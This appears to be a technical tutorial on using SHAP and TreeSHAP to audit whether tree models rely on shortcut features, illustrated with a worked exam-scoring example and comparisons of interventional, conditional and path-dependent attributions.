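# Using SHAP to check whether a model relies on a shortcut feature, and what feature-attribution audits cannot show

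## Shortcut features and the questions an audit must keep apart

Feature attribution divides a machine-learning model's prediction among the inputs that produced it. One of the most widely used methods is SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations. SHAP takes the difference between a single prediction and the model's average prediction, and assigns each input a share of it. The shares come from a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s for splitting the gains of a joint effort. In an attribution audit, a reviewer computes these shares for many predictions and compares them with what the model ought to depend on. The reviewer is usually worried that the model does well in testing because it relies on an input it should not, such as a hospital's mark in the corner of an X-ray or the length of an exam answer.

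That worry involves several questions, and SHAP helps answer some of them much more than others. An auditor who treats them as one question can approve a bad model or reject a good one.

### Tree models and a small example

A feature is one recorded property of a case, such as a patient's age or the number of words in an answer. The label is the outcome the model should predict, recorded for every case in the training data. A decision tree makes a prediction through a chain of questions about the features, such as whether the word count is above 200. The answer to each question leads either to another question or to a leaf, an end point that holds a prediction. Training picks questions that group cases with similar labels in the same leaf.

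Single trees tend to be crude or unstable, so practitioners combine many of them. A random forest, which Leo Breiman described in 2001, grows each tree on a different random draw of the training cases, considers only a few randomly chosen features for each question, and averages the trees' results. Gradient boosting grows trees in sequence, fits each new tree to what the earlier ones left unexplained, and sums their contributions. XGBoost, a software library that Tianqi Chen and Carlos Guestrin presented in 2016, is a common implementation of gradient boosting. People can read one small tree from top to bottom but not several hundred, so they turn to attributions.

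Suppose a tree model scores 100 exam answers from two yes/no features: whether the answer is long and whether it is correct. The score should track correctness.

| | Wrong | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 45 answers, score 0.1 | 5 answers, score 0.3 |
| Long | 5 answers, score 0.7 | 45 answers, score 1.0 |

The mean score is 0.545. A single tree with four leaves could produce these scores by splitting on length and then on correctness. If a score above 0.5 counts as a pass, the scorer passes every long answer and fails every short one, and its pass or fail result matches whether the answer is correct for 90 of the 100 answers.

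A model relies on a feature if changing that feature's value while holding the other inputs fixed changes the model's output. Lengthening a wrong answer raises its score from 0.1 to 0.7, and lengthening a correct one raises it from 0.3 to 1.0. Correcting a short answer adds only 0.2, and correcting a long one adds 0.3. The scorer therefore relies on both features, but at least twice as heavily on length. The example is simplified, since real systems rarely receive correctness as a ready-made input. It also doesn't specify why the scorer relies so heavily on length, though training on labels from graders who favor long answers would have this effect.

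### What makes a feature a shortcut

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut feature as one that helps a model on test data from the same source as its training data but fails on data that differ systematically. They trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than random guessing when the layout changed, because it had learned to rely on location and hardly used shape.

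Bellamy, Hernán and Beam (2022) give a causal account of the same failure in *A structural characterization of shortcut features for prediction*. Their example is a model that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays from four hospitals. Some of these hospitals treat more COVID patients than others, and each prints its own watermark, so the watermark predicts the disease. At a fifth hospital with a different watermark, or none, that link is gone, but lung opacity still indicates infection. They define a shortcut as a feature with at least one connection to the target that does not carry over from training to deployment. Whether a feature is a shortcut therefore depends on where the model is used. A model used only at the original four hospitals could keep relying on the watermark as long as their mix of patients held steady. The training data cannot show which features are shortcuts, because watermark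 and opacity both predict the label there, so identifying them requires knowledge of how hospitals work.

Whether a feature is a shortcut is also a separate question from whether it causes the target. Lung opacity is an effect of the infection, not a cause, but it is not a shortcut. Conversely, Bellamy and colleagues allow for a shortcut that causally affects the target in the training setting but not in deployment. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) classify Bellamy and colleagues' account under the view that shortcuts are non-causal correlations, but that view is narrower than the account.

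Li and colleagues point out that the field still lacks a unified formal definition, and they offer one that compares two features within a given model. For the exam scorer, this means comparing pairs of answers. A sound scorer would give the same verdict to two correct answers of different length, and different verdicts to a correct and a wrong answer of the same length. With its pass mark at 0.5, the exam scorer always gives different verdicts to the first kind of pair and the same verdict to the second. Its shortcut bias is therefore 1, the worst value on a scale from 0 to 1, even though it is right 90 times in 100.

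*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) uses a stricter test, in which a spurious feature must carry information about the label during training that the intended features lack, and carry none in deployment. If the exam scorer's label is correctness itself, length does not qualify, because the correctness feature already contains all the information about the label. If the label is a grader's mark that depends partly on length, length does qualify, provided that the marks no longer depend on length once the scorer is in use. Whether length counts as spurious can therefore depend on which label is meant, even when the model and its scores stay the same. A broader definition, based on what the tests have in common, is that a shortcut feature is an input that predicts the label in the data at hand through an unintended link that may fail elsewhere.

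### Gaming, and why a high score does not rule it out

A model games a measure when it scores well by tracking something the measure rewards instead of the quantity the measure's designers wanted. The word "games" does not imply intent. Geirhos and colleagues compare two students, Alice, who tried to understand a history chapter, and Bob, who memorized it. Bob gets the better grade on a multiple-choice exam about how many elephants Hannibal had. The paper also mentions an algorithm that learned to pause Tetris to avoid losing instead of learning to play it.

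A held-out test does not catch gaming if the test data contain the same shortcut. Developers normally make a test set by splitting one collection at random, so a correlation between length and correctness in the training data will usually appear in the test data too. On another hundred answers in the same proportions, the exam scorer would again get 90 right, but it would misjudge all ten answers in which length is a misleading sign of correctness.

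Tanaka and colleagues measured how much a model's good score can depend on a shortcut. Their models predict which of two optimisation algorithms will do better on a numerical problem, using summary features of the problem. Both algorithms use only the order of the values they find, so stretching the scale unevenly while preserving the order doesn't affect their performance, but it does change some of the features. On ordinary test problems, the model had an R² (the share of variation in the outcome that it explains) of 0.85. On stretched versions of the same problems, which have the same correct answers, R² fell to 0.23. A model given only the features that stretching doesn't change scored 0.45 on both. The main experiments used a neural network, but random forests and XGBoost gave similar results.

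*Transfer learning for T-cell response prediction* reports a comparable gap for a model that predicts whether a protein fragment will provoke an immune response. In its data, some source organisms have mostly positive cases and others mostly negative ones, and the model's scores shifted towards the majority class for each source. The paper measures performance by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Adjusting the evaluation for either the source or the type of molecule that presents the fragment to the immune system lowered AUC by 0.06. Adjusting for both lowered it by a further 0.07.

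### Leaks, proxies and features that are merely strong

Target leakage also produces scores that drop sharply in use, but because an input contains information about the label that would be unavailable at prediction time. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) says that leakage depends on the time of prediction, the population and the intended use. Its examples of leaking inputs include the target itself, a field that determines it, and anything recorded after the outcome. A field holding the teacher's final mark would therefore be a leak, but an answer's length is a shortcut because it is available whenever the exam scorer runs.

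Some leaks are hard to see. *Methodological Pitfalls in Predicting Ship Turnaround Time at Brazilian Ports* (2026) describes data in which the port, berth and mooring date together almost identify the answer. After a random split by row, 97 per cent of the test berthings shared this combination with a row in the training data, so a model could look up the answer instead of predicting it. A leak can also raise the score too little to look suspicious. In *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026), Sharma copied a random fifth of the test cases into the training data, and average AUC across eight datasets rose by only 1.5 percentage points (2.55 for random forests). That benchmark did not include inputs recorded after the outcome, which could inflate scores far more.

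Terminology varies between papers. *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2023) uses "feature-to-target leakage" when an informative variable is missing at deployment and gives "target leakage" a different meaning, while *Don't Push the Button!* (2024) defines spurious features as part of its treatment of leakage. An auditor does better to ask first whether the input will be available at deployment, and then whether its relationship with the label will hold.

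A proxy is a feature that carries information about another feature or about an unmeasured quantity. Many proxies are legitimate. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives the example of night-time brightness, which predicts the range of the tides because the phase of the moon drives both. Changing the tide would not brighten the night, but the link is stable, so a tide forecast that used brightness could do reasonably well. Geirhos and colleagues describe a more troubling case, in which a hiring tool at Amazon could infer an applicant's gender from the names of all-women colleges, so removing applicants' names from the résumés would not have helped.

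A feature can also rank high because it is a legitimate predictor. Lung opacity should strongly influence a model of lung disease, so finding it at the top of a ranking does not indicate a problem.

### Four questions about one feature

*Does the model rely on the feature?* Attribution audits start with this question. An auditor gets the evidence from the model, either by changing the feature while holding the other inputs fixed and recording how the output changes, or by estimating the dependence from attributions. *Auditing shortcut learning and misclassification in artificial intelligence-based breast cancer genomic subtyping* used an approximation to SHAP and found that a model relied on two clinical markers, the hormone receptor PR and the protein HER2. It takes their dominance as support for the hypothesis of shortcut learning. The scores support reliance, but whether the markers are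 a shortcut or just informative about the type of tumour depends on how well their link with the subtype holds in other patients, which attributions on the same data cannot show.

*Does the feature predict the label in the data?* An auditor can check this by comparing the feature with the label, or by measuring the accuracy of a simple predictor that uses only that feature. For the exam answers, length matches correctness in 90 of 100 cases. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* ran a fuller check on 839 questions from Spanish health-profession exams. It gave a simple classifier eleven surface features of the answer options, including length and position, to see whether such cues could reveal the correct option without medical knowledge. One comparison was a rule that always picks the longest option.

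A model may not rely most on the feature that best predicts the label. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) found in experiments that a neural network may rely more on a less predictive feature if it is easier to extract from the input. The paper also shows that when the shortcut and the intended feature are correlated, even the best possible classifier relies on the shortcut to some degree, so it counts only reliance beyond that classifier's as bias. The experiments did not include tree models, so the finding about easily extracted features may not apply to them, but the point about correlated features is statistical and does not depend on the kind of model.

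*Does the feature cause the outcome in the world?* Only an experiment that changes the feature in the world, or an observational study with defensible causal assumptions, can answer this. Padding a wrong answer raises its score from 0.1 to 0.7 because the scorer's output depends on length, but the added length does not make the answer correct.

*Is its use acceptable?* The evidence is the model's purpose, the conditions it will meet and the people its errors would hurt, and weighing these takes judgement. Bell and Wang surveyed 287 machine-learning papers on spurious correlations and shortcuts and found only 12 that framed the problem causally. In 126 papers the objection was that the correlation would not generalise, in 104 that it was irrelevant to the task, in 80 that it was harmful, and in 53 that a person would not use it; some papers gave more than one ground. These grounds can conflict.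 For example, the names of women's colleges might keep predicting a biased employer's decisions for years, and so generalise well, but a hiring tool should still not use them.

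## How Shapley values divide a prediction among features

The exam scorer gives a long correct answer 1.0, which is 0.455 above its mean score of 0.545. SHAP splits that 0.455 between length and correctness. The split is not straightforward because length adds 0.6 to the score of a wrong answer but 0.7 to that of a correct one. The extra 0.1 appears only when an answer is both long and correct, so it can't be credited to either feature alone. Shapley's formula handles such joint effects by averaging.

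### An average over orders

Someone who knows none of an answer's features expects it to get the mean score, 0.545. If she learns that the answer is long, her expectation changes, and if she then learns that it is also correct, her expectation reaches 1.0. Each feature is credited with the change it produces. The size of that change depends on the order, because a feature learned early can account for part of the change that a later one would have produced. A feature's Shapley value is therefore its average change over all possible orders, weighted equally.

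To put this in symbols, let M be the number of features, R one order in which they become known, and S<sub>R</sub> the set of features that come before feature i in that order. Let v(S) be the output to expect from the model when only the features in S are known. Then

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{M!}\sum_{R}\left[v(S_R\cup\{i\})-v(S_R)\right]$$

Many orders put the same features ahead of feature i, so the sum can run over sets instead, with N as the set of all features:

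$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\left[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\right]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before feature i. With three features, a feature comes first in a third of the orders and last in a third, and in the remaining third it follows just one of the other two. With two features, as in the exam scorer, each of the two orders has a weight of one half:

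$$\phi_L=\tfrac12\left[v(L)-v(\varnothing)\right]+\tfrac12\left[v(L,C)-v(C)\right]$$

The number of sets of features doubles with each added feature. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) puts the practical limit of the exact calculation at about ten features. SHAP software therefore uses approximations and faster methods for particular kinds of model.

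The function v is called the value function. For the long correct answer, v(∅) is the mean, 0.545, and v(L,C) is the actual score, 1.0. The formula does not supply v(L) or v(C). The scorer requires both features to produce a score, so someone has to decide what to use as its prediction when only one is known.

### What the three properties guarantee

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP and justified it by three properties. Local accuracy requires the base value and the credits to add up to the model's output for the case, so the two credits for the long correct answer must sum to 0.455. Missingness requires a feature that is absent from the case to get no credit. Every exam answer has both a length and a correctness value, so this property never applies in that example. Missingness does not guarantee that a feature the model ignores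 will get zero credit.

Consistency means that if a feature contributes at least as much in a new model as in the old one, whichever other features are already known, its credit must not fall. Suppose a developer retrains the scorer and length now contributes more to an answer's score, whichever other features are known. Length's credit for that answer cannot then go down. A drop would confuse anyone auditing successive versions.

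According to Lundberg and Lee's theorem, Shapley values are the only credits with all three properties. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) gave a counterexample in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. It uses a model that multiplies three features, each equal to 1 in the case at hand. If the features become known in a fixed order and each gets credit for how much it changes the prediction, all three properties hold, but the last feature gets all the credit even though the three play identical roles. To make Shapley values the only solution, the theorem also needs symmetry, the requirement that features that contribute equally to every set get equal credit. Lundberg and Lee had argued that this requirement was redundant.

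With symmetry added, the theorem is useful because it guarantees that two auditors who agree on a value function will get the same credits, unless one of them uses a method that breaks at least one of the properties. But Lundberg and Lee state their result for a given way of representing missing features, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) also notes that the theorem leaves the choice of value function open. Sundararajan and Najmi find so many versions of the value function in the literature, with such different results, that they call the uniqueness result meaningless for model explanation.

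Even with the value function settled, Shapley values can tell a reader little about what would happen if a feature changed. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model that multiplies several independent features, each averaging zero. Every feature gets the same credit, even if one value is much larger than the others, because the expected output stays at zero until the last feature becomes known. The Shapley properties require this equal split.

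### Two ways to fill in what is unknown

Interventional SHAP keeps the known values of the case and fills in the unknown features from background data, a sample of rows, without regard to the known ones. Conditional SHAP fills them in according to their distribution among cases that share the known values. In symbols, with x<sub>S</sub> for the known values and X for a randomly drawn case,

$$v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\right]\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\left[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\right]$$

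where the bar marks the features outside S. Some papers call the interventional version marginal and the conditional version observational.

The background data is all 100 exam answers. Half of them are correct, so under the interventional rule an answer known only to be long has an even chance of scoring 0.7 or 1.0, and v(L) is 0.85. Half are long, so an answer known only to be correct has an even chance of scoring 0.3 or 1.0, and v(C) is 0.65. The conditional rule averages over only the answers that have the known feature. Of the 50 long answers, 45 score 1.0 and 5 score 0.7, so v(L) is 0.97. The 50 correct answers average 0.93, which is v(C).

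| For a long correct answer | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing known | 0.545 | 0.545 |
| Only length known | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Only correctness known | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Both known | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| **SHAP value of length** | 0.3275 | 0.2475 |
| **SHAP value of correctness** | 0.1275 | 0.2075 |

Under the interventional rule, length changes the expected score by 0.305 if it is added first and by 0.35 if it is added second, so its credit is the average, 0.3275. Under the conditional rule, the changes are 0.425 and 0.07, which average 0.2475. The credits for length and the other feature sum to 0.455 under both rules, so local accuracy is no reason to prefer one rule over the other.

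An auditor would draw very different conclusions from the interventional and conditional credits, though. The interventional credits make length more than two and a half times as important as correctness for this answer. The conditional credits make the two almost equal, even though the scorer relies at least twice as heavily on length. This happens because 45 of the 50 correct answers are also long. Knowing that an answer is correct makes it more likely to be long, so the conditional rule gives correctness some of the credit for length.

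The conditional and interventional rules agree when the features are independent. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by the conditional expectation but assumed independence to compute it, which in practice produced interventional values. Usage has been divided since. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) adopts the interventional definition and identifies it as the version in the TreeSHAP software, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) says that the conditional version has become standard. A third version, path-dependent TreeSHAP, averages out unknown features using the training counts at each split. Campbell, Roder and colleagues (2021) show in *Exact Shapley Values for Local and Model-True Explanations of Decision Tree Ensembles* that it can differ slightly from the interventional version. Readers therefore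 can't tell which rule an audit used if it reports only "SHAP values".

### Credit for a feature the model ignores

The rules differ most clearly for a model that outputs only L, which is 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one, and does not use correctness. Its mean output on the same 100 answers is 0.5, which leaves 0.5 to divide among the features for a long correct answer.

Interventional SHAP gives the full 0.5 to length. Knowing that the answer is correct doesn't change the expected output, because the interventional rule still draws length from the whole collection, where half the answers are long. Under the conditional rule, knowing that the answer is correct raises the expected output from 0.5 to 0.9, because 90% of correct answers are long. If length is already known, correctness adds nothing. Conditional SHAP averages these two contributions, 0.4 and 0, so it gives correctness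 0.2 and length the remaining 0.3.

Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026), in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, prove the general result for two features. Let the model use only feature B, so that f(B,R) = g(B), and take a case with values b and r. The four conditional values are

$$v(\varnothing)=\mathbb{E}[g(B)],\quad v(R)=\mathbb{E}[g(B)\mid R=r],\quad v(B)=g(b),\quad v(B,R)=g(b)$$

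Adding R when B is already known moves the expectation from g(b) to g(b), which is no move at all. Only the order in which R comes first contributes, and it has a weight of one half:

$$\phi_R=\tfrac12\left(\mathbb{E}[g(B)\mid R=r]-\mathbb{E}[g(B)]\right)$$

The unused feature gets credit whenever knowing its value changes the expected output, which happens when that value is informative about the used feature. For the long correct answer, the credit for correctness is half of (0.9 − 0.5), or 0.2 as before. For a wrong answer, it is half of (0.1 − 0.5), or −0.2. Conditional SHAP would therefore show that correctness raises an answer's score and errors lower it. An auditor would hope to see this pattern in a sound scorer, but here it appears in a model that checks only length.

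The sign is no more dependable than the size. Mohseni and colleagues prove that it can reverse for the same model when the data change. If the correct answers in another collection were mostly short, the length-only model would appear to penalise correctness. Unused features can also receive credit in a model trained on real data. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients, and it used only three of the ten features. Conditional SHAP gave non-zero credit to the other seven.

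This does not violate the guarantee that a feature that contributes nothing gets nothing, as Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) explain in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. Shapley's properties apply to the value function, and the conditional value function changes when correctness becomes known. Most people have in mind a requirement about the model instead, that a feature should get zero if changing it never changes the output. Sundararajan and Najmi call this property Dummy. Of the two rules, only the interventional one satisfies it.

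### The dispute over which rule is right

Janzing and colleagues argue for the interventional rule in four steps.

1. An attribution should say how much each input contributed to the output.
2. The inputs cause the output, since the software computes the output from them. This holds whatever causes what in the world outside the computer.
3. The effect of a cause shows when someone sets it to a value. Merely observing the value also brings in everything that tends to go with it.
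4. Setting some inputs leaves the others with their ordinary joint distribution, so that is where the unknown features should come from.

They conclude that Lundberg and Lee's approximation is itself the right quantity, and that it is a mistake to replace it with better estimates of the conditional expectation.

Aas and colleagues, who set out to make that improvement, want v(S) to be close to the model's prediction when only the features in S are known. The conditional expectation is the best such guess under squared error. By this standard, the interventional v(L) of 0.85 is a poor guess, because the long answers in the collection average 0.97. The disagreement is therefore over the first step of Janzing and colleagues' argument, and the later steps don't resolve it.

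Aas and colleagues also warn that assuming features are independent can give very wrong explanations, even for a linear model. But they measure error by distance from the conditional Shapley values, so their warning should persuade only readers who already accept those values as the target.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that each rule is right for some purposes. An applicant refused a loan wants attributions true to the model, because the bank's model made the decision. A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response cares little about one particular model and wants attributions true to the data.

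They tested both cases. For the first, they trained a logistic regression to predict default on LendingClub loans, ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, and set the top features to their average values one at a time, up to ten. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the interventional ranking than with the conditional one. For the second, they took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to pick a few features from each correlated group and drop the others. Here the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes.

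The loan result confirms what interventional SHAP measures, but it follows almost directly from the definitions. In a linear model with coefficient β<sub>i</sub> and feature mean μ<sub>i</sub>, the interventional SHAP value is β<sub>i</sub>(x<sub>i</sub> − μ<sub>i</sub>), which is how far the output drops when someone sets the feature to its mean. The gene result is more informative, although it depends on the Lasso's tendency to drop correlated genes. Chen and colleagues found that an Elastic Net, a linear model that shares weight among correlated features, spreads the credit even under the interventional rule.

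Kumar and colleagues doubt that either rule works in general, and call the choice between them a catch-22. The interventional rule tests the model on unrealistic inputs, while the conditional rule requires modeling how all the features relate to one another and gives credits that depend on which features the analyst lists. Chen and colleagues show this dependence on the list in a linear model of five-year mortality, built from the health records of 25,535 people. The model didn't use body mass index, but when they added it to the list of features to explain, it received conditional credit and the importance of the features the model did use fell.

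Estimating the conditional expectation from limited data causes another problem. Sundararajan and Najmi consider a patient whose value on every feature is unique in the data, which can easily happen with precise measurements. Once any one feature is known, the only matching record is the patient's own, so the first feature in the order gets all the credit. Averaging over all orders then gives every feature an equal share, regardless of what the model does. Treating nearby values as matches avoids this, but the credits then depend on how close two values must be to match.

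Other proposals change the rules of the division. Kumar and colleagues report that Frye and colleagues suggest dropping symmetry and counting only orders in which causes come before their effects, so that a feature wholly determined by another gets no credit. They object that the results then vary with how much causal knowledge the analyst puts in. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) uses a value function that depends on both the model's output and how common the inputs are. This guarantees zero credit only to a feature that affects neither, so a feature the model ignores could still get some.

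### Combinations that could never occur

The main objection to the interventional rule is that it runs the model on impossible cases. Chen and colleagues trace this objection to Frye and colleagues, among others. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a dataset whose third feature is the product of the first two. When the first two are known, the rule fills in the third with values from other rows, which will almost never equal the product of those two. The model wasn't trained on such inputs, so its output for them may be arbitrary, but that output is still used to compute the credits.

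Mohseni and colleagues prove that whenever groups of features depend on one another, mixing them in this way produces inputs that are not distributed like real ones. In malware detection, a mixed input may pair one program's byte statistics with another's headers, a combination that no real file would contain.

Dishonest developers can also exploit the problem. KernelSHAP, a general-purpose SHAP estimator, runs a model on artificial cases. Kumar and colleagues describe how Slack and colleagues built models that discriminate on realistic cases but behave differently on these artificial ones, so the resulting attributions looked fair.

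Janzing and colleagues reply by distinguishing the true features of an object from the algorithm's inputs. The mixed values don't have to occur in a real case, because the program still accepts them and returns an output, and the attribution concerns the program. This shows that the interventional value is well defined, but not that the behaviour it measures will ever matter. If the third feature is the product of the first two, the model will never receive a mismatched value unless an earlier step in producing the inputs fails. We can therefore learn little about how the model will behave in use from credit that comes from such mismatches.

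Some combinations of feature values are possible but missing from the data. Suppose the exam collection had no long wrong answers and no short correct ones. A tree that split on length and a tree that split on correctness could then give identical scores to every answer in the collection. Conditional SHAP would divide the credit equally between the two features for both trees. Interventional SHAP would give all of it to length for the first tree and all of it to correctness for the second, based only on how the trees score combinations nobody had observed. An auditor still needs to know which tree she has, because students can write long wrong answers, and only the tree that splits on length would pass them.

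The interventional rule is therefore the right one for checking reliance. If changing a feature while the others stay fixed never changes the output, the feature's interventional credit is always zero. So a non-zero credit, calculated exactly, shows that the output responds to the feature for at least some combination of inputs. The auditor still has to check whether those combinations can occur. They do in the exam data, which has five long wrong answers and five short correct ones, so the auditor can see how the scorer treats them.

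A conditional credit does not support this inference, because it shows only whether the feature helps to predict the model's output. That can still be useful. Chen and colleagues suggest using it to find out whether a model depends implicitly on a sensitive attribute that its developers left out, though they add that a simple correlation analysis could also identify the features that stand in for it.

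### How background data set the comparison

An interventional SHAP value explains why a case's score differs from those of the background cases, so it depends on which background cases are used. Kumar and colleagues point out that the usual baseline, the mean score, may not correspond to any actual case. In the exam example, the mean is 0.545, but no answer receives that score.

The calculation is easier to follow one background row at a time. When that row is a short wrong answer, the long correct answer scores 0.9 higher. Length adds 0.6 if it changes before correctness and 0.7 if it changes after, so it is credited with the average, 0.65, and correctness with the remaining 0.25. When the background row is a long wrong answer, length is the same in both answers, so it gets no credit.

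| Background | Baseline score | Length | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 short wrong answers | 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| 5 short correct answers | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 5 long wrong answers | 0.7 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 45 long correct answers | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| All 100 answers | 0.545 | 0.3275 | 0.1275 |

The last row is the average of the other four, weighted by the number of answers in each. In this example, 45 of the 100 comparisons behind the SHAP value are between two long correct answers, so they contribute zero to the average.

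Two tools can compute different credits from the same 100 answers. Some methods draw each unknown feature separately instead of taking them all from one row. Sundararajan and Najmi show that this changes the total the credits must add up to. In the exam data, drawing features separately makes all four kinds of answer equally common, so the baseline falls to 0.525 and the credits rise to 0.3375 for length and 0.1375 for correctness.

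Sometimes a narrow background is deliberate. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest explaining a refused loan against a baseline that matches the applicant on everything she can't change, such as her age. Her age then gets no credit, and the explanation covers only features she could change. That may help the applicant, but it would hide any reliance on age from an auditor.

The same thing can happen by accident if an auditor takes her background from answers that passed. Those are the 50 long answers, and their mean score is 0.97. The long correct answer scores only 0.03 above that mean, and SHAP credits that whole difference to correctness. Length gets zero credit on every passing answer, although it is the reason the scorer passed them.

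## How TreeSHAP computes attributions for tree models

The number of feature sets doubles with each added feature, so a full Shapley calculation with 30 features needs about a billion values of v. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) point out that computing exact Shapley values is NP-hard in general, so a method that always avoids this growth probably doesn't exist. Sampling some of the sets is faster but gives noisy estimates. For their kidney-disease data, with 333 features and 10,745 patient visits, Lundberg and colleagues put the processor time needed for low-noise estimates at almost two days.

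TreeSHAP avoids the problem by using the structure of trees. Shapley values are additive, so a feature's credit in a sum of models is the sum of its credits in the individual models. The algorithm can therefore explain an ensemble one tree at a time and add up the results (or average them, for a random forest). A single tree is also a sum, in which each leaf contributes its value if the case reaches it and zero otherwise. Whether a case reaches a leaf depends only on the features along the path to it, so the algorithm can leave all other features out of that leaf's calculation.

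TreeSHAP has two variants, path-dependent and interventional, which fill in unknown features differently.

### The path-dependent algorithm

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) introduced the path-dependent variant. To find v(S), the algorithm works down from the root of the tree. At a split on a known feature, it follows the branch that the case takes. At a split on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and averages the results, weighting each branch by the share of training cases that went that way. The trained model stores the number of training cases that took each branch, so the algorithm needs no background data.

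Suppose the exam tree splits on length and then on correctness, and that its training data were the 100 answers. An answer known only to be long goes down the long branch, where 45 of the 50 training answers were correct and the average score, v(L), is 0.97. For an answer known only to be correct, TreeSHAP follows both branches at the root, weighting each by one half, and then takes the correct branch on each side. The scores there are 0.3 and 1.0, so v(C) is 0.65. For the long correct answer, Shapley's formula then gives length a credit of 0.3875 and correctness a credit of 0.0675.

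Repeating this walk for every set of features would still take exponential time. The fast version goes through the tree once and handles all the sets together. For each feature i on the path to a leaf, it records two numbers:

- o<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the case's own value leads along the path, and 0 if it leads elsewhere.
- z<sub>i</sub> is the share of training cases that followed the path at the split on that feature.

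A known feature multiplies the leaf's weight by o<sub>i</sub>, and an unknown one multiplies it by z<sub>i</sub>. If P is the set of features on the path, m their number and y the leaf's value, the leaf adds this amount to the credit of feature i:

$$y\,(o_i-z_i)\sum_{S\subseteq P\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\prod_{j\in S}o_j\prod_{j\in P\setminus(S\cup\{i\})}z_j$$

For the leaf that holds long correct answers, y is 1.0 and both features have o = 1. Length has z = 0.5 and correctness has z = 0.9, so the leaf adds 0.5 × ½(0.9 + 1), or 0.475, to length's credit. The other three leaves add 0.0175, −0.0825 and −0.0225, which brings the total to 0.3875.

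The sum has a term for every set of features on the path, but its Shapley weights depend only on the size of the set, so the algorithm keeps one running total per size. The EXTEND step updates these totals each time the path splits on a new feature. The UNWIND step removes a feature from the totals. The algorithm uses UNWIND at each leaf to calculate each feature's attribution, and also when a path splits on the same feature again, so that the feature isn't counted twice.

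TreeSHAP explains one prediction in O(TLD²) time, where T is the number of trees, L is the largest number of leaves in any tree, and D is the greatest depth. The D² arises because a path has at most D features and unwinding each one takes at most D steps. The direct method takes O(TL2<sup>M</sup>) time, where M is the number of features. For 1,000 trees of depth 10 over 100 features, 2<sup>M</sup> alone is about 10<sup>30</sup>, while TLD² is about 100 million. Lundberg and colleagues report explaining an XGBoost model of that size in 0.08 seconds.

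### One scorer, two trees

A tree that splits on correctness first can give exactly the same four scores, but the path-dependent calculation changes. For an answer known only to be long, it averages the two branches at the root with equal weights, giving ½(0.7 + 1.0) = 0.85. For an answer known only to be correct, it follows the branch for correct answers, where the average score is 0.93.

| For a long correct answer | Length first | Correctness first | Interventional, either tree |
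|---|---|---|---|
| Only length known | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Only correctness known | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| **Credit for length** | 0.3875 | 0.1875 | 0.3275 |
| **Credit for correctness** | 0.0675 | 0.2675 | 0.1275 |

The two trees give every answer the same score, but an auditor would conclude from the first that length matters almost six times as much as correctness, and from the second that correctness matters more.

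In each tree, path-dependent TreeSHAP gives the root feature its conditional value and the other feature its interventional value. The resulting credits fall outside the range between the interventional and conditional credits. Length's path-dependent credit is above both (0.3275 and 0.2475, respectively) for one tree and below both for the other.

Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, prove that path-dependent TreeSHAP can give different attributions for two trees that compute the same function, even when a training algorithm would be about equally likely to choose either tree. Their two trees use the same two features but split on them in opposite orders. The first split of each tree separates the labels almost equally well, so a small change in the data could decide which tree training produces. In at least 27 per cent of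 cases, path-dependent TreeSHAP ranks the two features in opposite orders for the two trees. A larger training set would not fix this, because the path-dependent value function in general converges to neither the conditional nor the interventional one. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) calls this the path dependency problem and traces it to an implicit assumption that the feature at each split is independent of the others. When the features are independent, the path-dependent and interventional values agree.

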